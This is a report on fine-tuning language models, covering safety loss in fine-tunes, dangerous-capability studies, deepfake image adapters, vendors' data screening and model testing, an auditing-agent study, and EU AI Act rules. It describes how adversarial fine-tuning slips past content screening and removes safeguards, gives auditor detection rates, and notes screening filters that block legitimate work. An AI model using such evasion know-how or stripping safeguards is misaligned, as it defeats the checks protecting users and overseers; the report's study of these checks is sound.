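In most of these experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the models themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested models that other people had fine-tuned and posted on Hugging Face. Eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B averaged 4.9 points below Meta's own chat version on a combined score from five safety benchmarks. The derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average drop.

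The Llama average overstates the effect, because one of the eight models is the version from before Meta trained it to be a chat assistant. Without it, the average drop is about 3.1 points, and one of the remaining seven models was safer than Meta's version. The sample is small, favours well-documented models and deliberately includes some unsafe ones, so it cannot establish a typical figure. It suggests, though, that public fine-tunes often lose less safety than laboratory results would imply. The same eight models lost more on knowledge and reasoning, 9.5 points on average, so some of their makers may have had a more obvious problem than safety to fix first.

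Safety scores also vary by chance. When Fraser and colleagues trained a model five times on the same data with the same settings, one version could carry out 73% of unsafe requests and another 82%. Cao and colleagues found a median gap of 5 points between otherwise identical versions, and a maximum of 26. For four of their 40 combinations of model and dataset, one version crossed the 10-point line while another did not. A fine-tuner whose model passed a safety test would need to test it again after retraining it on the same data.

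A higher compliance rate matters most where people are likely to make harmful requests. The hospital's staff would rarely ask a summary-writing tool how to rob a bank. Qi and colleagues give the example of a study assistant for high-school students. Its maker trusts the original model's safeguards and never checks whether they still work after fine-tuning. Complying with a harmful request does not always cause serious harm, however. Fraser and colleagues found that some answers counted as fulfilling a request for hate speech contained nothing very hateful, while others were highly toxic.

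#### What reduces the loss

A lower learning rate helps, but Zhang and colleagues found that it usually reduced accuracy on the task. A fine-tuner who looks only at accuracy would therefore tend to choose the higher, more damaging rate.

Another approach is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. In tests by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. The rate was 21.8% when they added 250 refusal examples to the dataset and 22.1% when they added 1,000.

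The choice of safety examples may matter more than their number. *DataRx* favours requests where the model's own answer is furthest from a safe refusal, so that training corrects the model's weaknesses. With randomly chosen safety examples equal to 1% of the data, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to an average of 59.23% of harmful prompts across seven tasks. With examples chosen by this method, the average was 13.70%. In some of the paper's other tests, random examples made the model less safe.

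*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that models trained on data with too many refusals began to reject harmless questions. A model that refused to summarise the notes of a patient who had taken an overdose would be useless to the hospital.

Han and Takahashi instead repaired models after fine-tuning. They used the original chat model to calculate a small add-on that anyone could attach to its derivatives without further training. The add-on raised the Llama group's safety score by about 8.5 points, more than the group had lost, with little change in general ability or refusals of harmless requests. In the Qwen group, safety gains came with a larger drop in general ability and a larger rise in refusals of harmless requests.

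None of this stops someone who wants to remove the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removing them as much easier with open-weight models than with closed ones.

### Dangerous abilities

A model without safeguards can only give the help it is capable of giving, so the next question is how much ability fine-tuning adds. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose the original developer trained a model with compute C, and someone then improved it. Without the improvement, reaching the same score would have taken a larger amount of training compute, C′. Then

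compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Their survey includes Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. On some tests of maths and factual knowledge it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was at least 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the original compute. The European Commission's one-third criterion requires over 300 times as much.

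Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, but the team estimated the gains from published results and ran no experiments of its own. Several of the techniques, such as prompting a model to reason step by step, involve no fine-tuning. The gains can also be very narrow. InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks. The benchmarks in the survey covered skills such as maths, coding and answering questions, so the gains do not measure how much fine-tuning would help someone build a weapon.

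#### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI tested for dangerous abilities more directly before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

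The team mainly compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its internal threshold for "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. For biology, the team also compared the fine-tuned model with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

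The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four sets of biology questions and did worse on the other three. Part of its improvement over the released version came from answering questions that the released version refuses. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1.

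Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attack takes several steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which training on hacking puzzles did not fix.

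Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models, but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in this study, so it probably underestimated them and overstated gpt-oss's advance over them. However, it used little training data and simple tools, so a well-funded attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to release the model.

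Wallace and colleagues found that fine-tuning did not push gpt-oss over the High capability threshold in biology. That result is now more than a year old, and it is weak evidence about models that start closer to the threshold. In 2025, OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace.

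#### Later work on misuse

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026) reports that fine-tuning closed a substantial part of the gap between several open-weight models and a stronger closed model on tasks related to chemical weapons. This is compatible with the OpenAI result, because a weaker model can get much closer to the leading model without overtaking it. But it means that a developer cannot treat an open-weight model's tested ability as its upper limit.

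Nobody has settled how to estimate that limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include malicious fine-tuning, but that it is still unclear how to do this rigorously. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls misuse evaluation "methodologically immature", partly because developers often disclose little about how they do it.

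The same paper describes human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. One trial from March 2026 compared how novices with access to several leading models and novices with only internet search performed on biosecurity tasks. A trial that gave one group an original model and another a fine-tuned version would show more directly whether fine-tuning adds to the danger. The gpt-oss study relied on test questions and simulated exercises, many of them harmless stand-ins for the real task.

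### Documented harm

The largest body of evidence from outside the laboratory concerns deepfakes, realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, counted downloadable image models built to produce them. It found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users downloaded these models 14,908,183 times between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024.

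About 80% of the models were LoRA adapters. The original image model can already draw a person, and the adapter teaches it one particular face. Some creators reported using as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes.

The tag is misleading because some of the people depicted were hardly celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labelled a separate set of over 2,000 deepfake models from Civitai and Hugging Face, and judged that 96% depicted women. They found no sign that the people depicted had consented.

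The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts. Half of these accounts had posted only one model, but a small group was very active, and one account had posted 975. Acting against the most active accounts could therefore remove many models, but it would not reach the many people who make a single model of someone they know or follow.

The study measured the supply of models and did not count abusive images or victims. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and a download does not show what someone made with the model. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and well under 1% had the tag "nude". Those figures may be too low, since Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people and creators had a reason to avoid such tags. Many creators hinted at sexual use in their descriptions, and 14 of the 100 most-downloaded models depicted performers in adult films. The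 count also leaves out models shared privately.

Three months later, Williams and colleagues wrote that verifiable cases of concrete harm from modified models were "surprisingly scarce". They suggested this might be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm. News reports of AI misuse also tend not to specify which model was involved or whether anyone had modified it. Williams and colleagues thought it plausible that some known cases of deepfake abuse involved modified models, but could not confirm it.

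The two findings are compatible because Hawkins and colleagues found publicly available tools, while Williams and colleagues looked for a complete chain from a modification to an injury. A woman who discovers fake intimate pictures of herself usually cannot find out which model produced them, so the lack of verified cases is weak evidence of how often such harm occurs.

The strongest experimental evidence is that fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards, which several independent teams have measured on models from many developers. The teams tested only the models' answers, so their results don't show how often people have used harmful help from a fine-tuned product. The evidence on weapons and cyberattacks is weaker even in the laboratory. It comes from a few studies whose tests only approximated the real tasks, and the most thorough was a developer's assessment of its own model, which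 it wanted to release.

The models used for image abuse are public and have been downloaded millions of times. Fine-tuning enables most of them to depict a chosen person, so the link between the modification and the risk is unusually direct. Making them takes little data, little computing power and no frontier model, so a rule that covered only the most capable models or the largest fine-tunes would miss nearly all of them.

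## How do companies that sell fine-tuning enforce their own rules?

Companies that sell fine-tuning already use some of the controls that a law might require. They set terms of use, and some screen the customer's data before training and test the finished model before releasing it. Outsiders can read many of these rules but have little evidence of how companies apply them. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Thinking Machines do not appear to publish how many fine-tuning jobs they reject, or how many customers they suspend for misusing a fine-tuned model.

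### Opening an account and accepting the terms

Suppose the hospital wants a company to train a model on its 20,000 pairs of ward notes and discharge summaries. OpenAI, which stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, would turn it away. Microsoft requires a subscription to Azure, its cloud platform, a project on Foundry, its service for AI models, and a user role that permits fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab, which runs Tinker, asks for accurate account details. Under its *Service Terms of Use*, last updated in January 2026, customers also confirm that they are not on a sanctions list or based in a country under comprehensive sanctions, but the company does not commit to checking this. None of these requirements makes the hospital explain what the model is for, as a know-your-customer check would.

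The hospital would then break Tinker's standard terms, which prohibit customers from uploading health information. An enterprise customer can sign a separate agreement that overrides the standard terms. The terms also ban uses that break the law or promote hatred or violence, and anything else that the company considers harmful or objectionable.

Customers often have to follow the model maker's rules as well. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers hosted models through a service called Bedrock. The AWS document *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* includes Anthropic's terms, which require customers to follow Anthropic's usage policy. Thinking Machines leaves such terms to the customer and the model's maker, and accepts no responsibility for them. A developer that attached restrictions to its open-weight model would have to enforce them itself, and it would have no obvious way to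 see what Thinking Machines' customers were doing.

Thinking Machines Lab has a stricter policy for its own models. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, dated July 2026, covers modified versions of the weights and prohibits customers from removing safeguards to produce banned content. Banned content includes nonconsensual realistic intimate images of real people and help with weapons capable of mass casualties.

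### Screening the data

Microsoft gives the fullest description of data screening in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which dates from when GPT-4o was among the newest models it offered for fine-tuning. Microsoft says it checks the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training starts. If the harmful content exceeds a set severity, the job fails. Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and does not charge for the job. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

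This kind of filter can block legitimate work. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) asked Microsoft for help with a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Ayala's organisation had permission to adjust the content filters on its deployed models, but Microsoft still rejected the training data for violence. Ayala's organisation could not solve this by removing the flagged examples, because the classifier needed them. The hospital could have the same problem if its ward notes describe overdoses and stabbings.

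OpenAI also screens training files. When it rejects one, the customer may see an error message that the file contains "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports running every example through the company's public moderation tool, which flagged none of them. Customers in another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, describe similar rejections, and one complains that OpenAI blocked a dataset a month after the customer had prepared it. These are the customers' own accounts, and their data may have broken the rules without their realizing it. But they suggest that a file can pass OpenAI's public tool and still fail its private screening, which makes a rejection hard to predict or contest.

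The other companies commit to less. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that the company may use automated tools to detect breaches of its terms, but describes no separate screening of training data. Its most specific commitment is that AWS may block requests involving images of child sexual abuse and report them to the authorities. Thinking Machines reserves the right to review customers' data, by hand or automatically, but accepts no obligation to do so.

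### Training and testing the model

Training can take less than an hour. A customer's log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows that OpenAI's service validated the files in seven seconds and had created the new model about 47 minutes after the job started. The safety evaluation could then begin, but it failed three times because of an internal error, so the customer could not use the trained model.

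According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests every finished model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, propaganda and advice on how to commit illicit acts. Each category has a pass mark, which the guide does not disclose. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed.

Microsoft simulates conversations with the finished model and looks for harmful answers in the same four categories it uses for training data. If the model produces too many, the customer cannot deploy it and does not pay for the training. Microsoft's list is narrower than OpenAI's and has no category for illicit advice, so a model that readily explained how to commit fraud would not necessarily fail.

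Google offers an evaluation too, but Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes it as optional. Thinking Machines' terms mention no safety test that a model must pass before the customer takes it away.

### Release, monitoring and suspension

At Microsoft, the hospital would use its new model through Foundry, and no other customer could use the model. Microsoft would filter requests and answers in real time. It also looks for patterns of use that suggest a breach of its rules. When it finds one, it may select a sample of the customer's requests and answers for review. An AI model usually reviews the sample first, and authorised employees review it if necessary. In the European Economic Area, only employees based there may do this.

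The hospital might not want Microsoft's staff to read patients' details. Customers can apply for modified monitoring, which removes human review and the data storage that goes with it. Automated review can continue, and if it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again.

OpenAI's published procedure is more definite, but it was written for newer models than the ones customers can fine-tune. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches a high-risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5. OpenAI can also block a single end user if the customer attaches an identifier to each person's requests, but it currently has no way to lift such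 a block.

AWS may email a customer to ask about a suspected breach, and may suspend the account if the customer does not reply. For some models, including Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it also keeps requests and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse. AWS does not list those two among the models that customers can fine-tune.

Tinker is different because customers can download the weights of many of the models they fine-tune. Once the hospital ran such a model on its own computers, Thinking Machines could no longer filter the model's answers, watch how staff used it or withdraw it. The company can suspend an account immediately if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rules or created a security risk, but suspension would not disable a model the customer had already downloaded.

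Customers have few formal ways to challenge a decision. Microsoft tells them in its error messages to fix the data and resubmit the job, and OpenAI suggests in its guide that they retrain with the failed categories in mind. Neither company's fine-tuning instructions describe an appeal. Complaints can still work. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a dataset that had once produced an acceptable model now produced one that failed OpenAI's tests, with the settings unchanged. According to a reply, OpenAI had issued an update to stop this happening again.

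Customers can take disputes with Thinking Machines to confidential arbitration, by default in San Francisco. In most cases, the company limits its liability to $100 or the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Because the rulings are confidential, other customers and regulators cannot learn from them how the company interprets its rules.

### Which models, and what the companies keep

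The most capable closed models are mostly unavailable for fine-tuning. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft lists a GPT-5 model for supervised fine-tuning. In September 2025, Google Cloud listed models from its Gemini 2.5 and 2.0 families for fine-tuning. The following spring, a customer asked on Google's forum what to do once Gemini 2.5 Pro was retired, since Google did not yet offer fine-tuning for any Gemini 3 model (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*).

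Customers can no longer start new fine-tuning jobs for Claude on Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku in one American region, but AWS accepts no new fine-tuning jobs for a model once it has "Legacy" status. Claude 3 Haiku reached that status in the region on 10 March 2026, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, and AWS retired it there on 10 September. By the end of September, the same rule had closed every Llama model on the list to new jobs, leaving only Amazon's own models available.

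The table shows the position in late 2026 as far as the companies' documents allow. Google's entry uses the older list of models because the current one was not available.

| Company | Models customers can fine-tune | Main prohibitions | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for active existing customers only | Data or outputs that break its usage policies | Versions of the model from the last three passes through the data; no retention period found for training files |
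| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families; some Llama, Phi and Mistral models | Violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content above a set level | Uploaded data and the model until the customer deletes them; only the pass or fail result of the safety test |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 and 2.0 models (September 2025); open models such as Llama 3.1 | No list specific to fine-tuning found | No retention period found |
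| Amazon | Its own Nova and Titan models; some open-weight models by reinforcement fine-tuning | Breaches of its own terms or the model maker's | The model, but not the training data once the job ends |
| Thinking Machines | Open-weight models, including large Qwen models; its own models | Unlawful, hateful or violent uses; uploading health or financial data | Customer data for as long as the service or the law requires; normally 30 days to export it after an account closes |

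The entries for open models at Google, Amazon and Thinking Machines come from Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning* and InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025).

Some of these retention rules protect privacy but make later investigation harder. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* states that Bedrock stores no training data after the job is complete. If the hospital's model began giving dangerous advice six months later, AWS could not re-examine the examples unless the hospital had kept them. Microsoft might still have them, but the customer can delete them at any time. Microsoft's log of the safety test contains only "deployable" or "not deployable", so an investigator could not tell from it whether the model had passed easily or only just.

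### OpenAI's closure

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable:

- On 7 May 2026, OpenAI announced the closure and barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting.
- On 2 July 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs.

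Customers can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base model. For some customers, that date has passed. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the end date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. By late July, it had not announced an end date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini, and it normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring such models.

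OpenAI's notice gives no reason for closing the service. The company did explain its separate decision to retire the older base models in October, saying it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose the right model.

OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers are also losing a tool for checking their own work. In its guide, OpenAI tells customers to set up tests before they fine-tune, but it has scheduled its testing platform to shut down on 30 November 2026, five weeks before it stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs. The company recommends moving tests to another product, Promptfoo.

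Fine-tuning of OpenAI's models will continue outside OpenAI. *Fine-tune gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini only on Microsoft Foundry* (davevoutila, 2026) announced in February 2026 that Microsoft would keep training open to existing customers of those two models, and would be the only company offering it from April. Hundreds of customers had already used fine-tuned versions. A customer who moves from OpenAI to Microsoft becomes subject to Microsoft's checks instead of OpenAI's, although the law hasn't changed and what the customer wants to train may not have either. Anyone can also download gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, and fine-tune them without using a service.

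### How well the checks work

The experiments with insecure code and number lists showed that screening the data cannot be enough by itself. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) gave a similar warning in January 2024 about examples that moderation tools did not flag. OpenAI and Microsoft therefore have good reason to test the finished model too.

Their tests also have gaps. Neither company's list has a category for deception, which increased in some of the emergent misalignment experiments. Both companies describe fixed pass marks rather than a comparison with the original model. Suppose the original gives harmful answers to 1% of test questions, the hospital's version to 4%, and the service allows 5%. The hospital's version would pass, and the hospital would not learn that the rate had quadrupled. These percentages are invented because the companies' guides do not give the real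 thresholds.

#### An automated auditor

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested a more thorough check, in which an AI agent investigated each fine-tuning job and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. This auditor, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the original and fine-tuned models, and run a standard test of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt the test to what it had found in the data.

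The researchers made 13 fine-tuned models through OpenAI's service. Eight came from attacks in earlier research, which used data that ordinary content screening would not catch. The other five came from harmless projects, such as training on protein data or on Kashmiri, a language with little available text. The auditor examined each model 20 times with each set of tools, so each set was used in 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones.

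A service has to choose the score at which it blocks a model. A lower cut-off catches more harmful models but also blocks more harmless ones. The table shows how often audits of harmful models raised an alarm at cut-offs that allowed false alarms in 0%, 1% or 5% of audits of harmless models.

| What the auditor could use | Detection at 0% false alarms | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
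| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Data and questions, with ten audits reviewed by a further auditor | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the auditor detected more than twice as many harmful models with all its tools as it did with the training data alone. But testing a model without seeing its training data worked worst, because the auditor needed the data to decide what to ask. This suggests that a service should test the finished model while it still has the customer's examples, and that an outside inspector with access only to the model would miss a great deal.

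The 1% figure is fragile because there were only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. For the auditor with every tool, allowing no false alarms reduced detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. Five harmless projects also cannot represent the variety of work that customers bring to a commercial service. Combining the verdicts of several audits gave much steadier results, with detection at about 50% for both 0% and 1% false alarms, but it requires at least ten times as many audits.

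Even a real false-alarm rate of 1% could cause trouble if few customers mean harm. The share of alarms that are correct is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of jobs that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Suppose a service receives 10,000 jobs and 10 of them are harmful, so that p is 0.1%. With d at 56.2% and f at 1%, the auditor would catch about 6 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs. Only about 5% of its alarms would be correct. If 5% of jobs were harmful, about 75% of its alarms would be correct. In the first case, a service that blocked every flagged job would mostly punish innocent customers, so it would need people to review the alarms. Without published figures on harmful jobs, nobody outside the companies can tell which case is closer to reality.

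Egler and colleagues do not think the auditor is ready for commercial use, because attackers would still often succeed. Their results are more than a year old. Claude Sonnet 4 was a better auditor than the two other models they tried, so a newer model might improve on these rates, though attackers could improve too.

Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes answered harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful. The study counted an alarm about it as a mistake because the training had an innocent purpose. A company trying to catch malicious customers would agree, but one trying to keep unsafe models out of use would want the alarm. A law requiring services to audit fine-tuning jobs would have to specify which of these goals the audits should serve before anyone could judge whether an auditor was accurate enough.

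## When does EU law treat a fine-tuner as the provider of a new model?

Under the EU's AI Act, a fine-tuner takes on the duties of a model provider only if the fine-tuning changes the model significantly. The European Commission judges this mainly by whether the fine-tuner used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model, which hardly any fine-tuner does. A separate rule, with no compute threshold, applies to AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment.

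The Act does not define when a modified model gets a new provider. As Hacker and Holweg point out, its article on modification covers high-risk systems but not general-purpose models, the broadly capable kind that most people fine-tune. The Act addresses changes to these models only in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. According to recital 97, a general-purpose model can be "modified or fine-tuned into new models". Under recital 109, the duties of a provider who modifies or fine-tunes a model should cover only that change.

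Hacker and Holweg reject one possible reading of Recital 109, that it applies only to the original developer, because that developer often knows nothing about the fine-tuning. They add that, under that reading, a company could fine-tune one of the most capable models on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the risks of the result.

In July 2025 the European Commission set out its own answer in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it has committed to basing its enforcement on the guidelines.

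### The one-third criterion

Under the guidelines, a fine-tuner becomes a provider if all of these conditions hold:

1. The model is general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, this means that it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, or images or video from text.
2. The fine-tuner places the modified model on the EU market. Offering it for download or through an app counts. So does internal use, if the process is essential to a service for other people or affects their rights, so the hospital's in-house summary tool might qualify.
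3. The fine-tuner is not the original developer and is not acting on its behalf. Whatever the original developer does to its own model after pre-training, the Commission treats the result as the same model.
4. The modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale danger specific to the most capable models, for example to public health or security.

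The one-third criterion belongs to the last condition. If C is the training compute of the original model and M is the compute used for the modification, the Commission expects a significant change when

M > C / 3.

The guidelines call this criterion "indicative", so a fine-tuner that changes a model greatly with little compute might still count as a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room for this, because it describes fine-tuners as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass the one-third threshold. A fine-tuner far below the threshold can therefore be fairly confident that the Commission will not pursue it as a provider, though a court could disagree.

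The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models. Training on a given dataset takes ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters, so the same job could fall above or below a fixed threshold depending on the model. The Commission also wanted a test that is simple to check. It acknowledged that few modifications currently meet the criterion and called it "primarily forward-looking". The guidelines include no measurements to show why the fraction should be a third rather than, say, a tenth.

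### A worked example

Consider an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula given earlier, which the guidelines also use, the original training took

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

and a third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. Suppose one company fine-tunes the model on the 6,000 examples from the insecure-code experiment, again assumed to average 300 tokens each. Another company makes industrial pumps and fine-tunes the same model on 200 million tokens of manuals and repair logs. Each makes one pass over its data.

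| Fine-tune | Training tokens | Compute | How far below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 1.8 million | 7.6 × 10^17 FLOP | 2.8 million times |
| Pump manuals | 200 million | 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP | 25,000 times |
| Smallest fine-tune to reach the line | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | – |

To reach the line, the first company would need nearly 17 billion examples of the same length.

The Commission accepts a fine-tuner's estimate of compute if it is off by no more than 30%. For most general-purpose models, the estimate covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For systemic-risk models, the most capable class, it also covers compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including data the developer later discards.

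This could matter for reinforcement fine-tuning, where the model generates many attempts at each task. The compute used to generate discarded attempts would probably count for a systemic-risk model, but for other models it is less clear that generating them "directly" contributes to the update.

### When the original compute is unknown

Some developers do not disclose how much compute they used. If a fine-tuner cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold:

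- For a systemic-risk model, the line is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The substitute threshold is usually stricter than the real one, so a developer that keeps its training compute secret can make the law stricter for fine-tuners. The 70-billion-parameter model falls below 10^25 FLOP, so a fine-tuner who could not find out its training compute would have to use a threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about one sixty-third of the real threshold, and the fine-tuner would reach it after roughly 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. This should seldom happen with open-weight models, because anyone who knows the number of parameters and training tokens can estimate the compute.

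Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below even the stricter threshold. The pump maker's 200 million tokens are about 1/400 of the number needed to reach it.

### Who controls the weights, and whose name is on the model

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's service, it can be unclear which of them has modified the model. The European Commission says in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor and that each case needs its own assessment.

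When OpenAI trains a customer's version of GPT-4.1 and keeps the weights, OpenAI may count as the modifier. The result would then be another version of its own model, and there would be no new provider. A Tinker customer who downloads the trained weights looks more like the modifier. Microsoft trains and hosts customers' versions of GPT-4o but did not develop the original, and the footnote does not make clear whether Microsoft, OpenAI or the customer is the modifier.

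Below the one-third threshold, the duties seem to stay with the original developer. The law firm Orrick draws this conclusion in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), but notes that the guidelines only imply it. The original developer would then be responsible for a model that someone else had changed, perhaps without its knowledge.

Orrick sees an exception when the fine-tuner puts the modified model on the market under its own name or trademark. Hacker and Holweg reach a similar conclusion by analogy with the rule for high-risk systems. They argue a company that puts its name on a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties, even if it has trained nothing, because it lends the model its reputation. They think the company could avoid these duties by using a made-up name that does not identify it.

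If putting your own brand on a fine-tuned model is enough to make you its provider, the one-third criterion exempts far fewer people than it appears to. Many fine-tuners publish models under their own names, and some of them could become providers after training on a few thousand examples. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's stated aim of sparing the vast majority of developers who build on existing models from providers' obligations. Neither the Commission nor a court has settled whether branding is enough.

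### What a new provider must do

A fine-tuner that counts as the provider of a new model after modifying an ordinary general-purpose one has fairly light duties, because the European Commission limits them to the modification. It must document the changes for the authorities and for businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of that data. A fine-tuner based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

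A fine-tuner treated as a provider does not have to prepare the documentation or appoint a representative if it releases the modified model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and basic information about the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The duties are much heavier if the original is a systemic-risk model, because the Commission then presumes that the modified version is one too. The fine-tuner must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These are the only duties in this part of the Act that require a fine-tuner to look for dangerous behaviour. A fine-tuner who becomes the provider of a model without systemic risk must document the training data used, but does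 not have to check whether the model has become deceptive or violent.

### How the rule changed from the draft

The Commission considered a much lower threshold. The draft in the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, published in April 2025, used fixed amounts of compute instead of a share of the original model's training compute.

| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
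|---|---|---|
| Line for most general-purpose models | About 3 × 10^21 FLOP | A third of the original compute |
| Line for systemic-risk models | About 3 × 10^24 FLOP | A third of the original compute |
| Modification that takes the total past 10^25 FLOP | Fine-tuner takes on systemic-risk duties | No equivalent rule |
| Further training by the original developer | Could create a distinct model | Always the same model |

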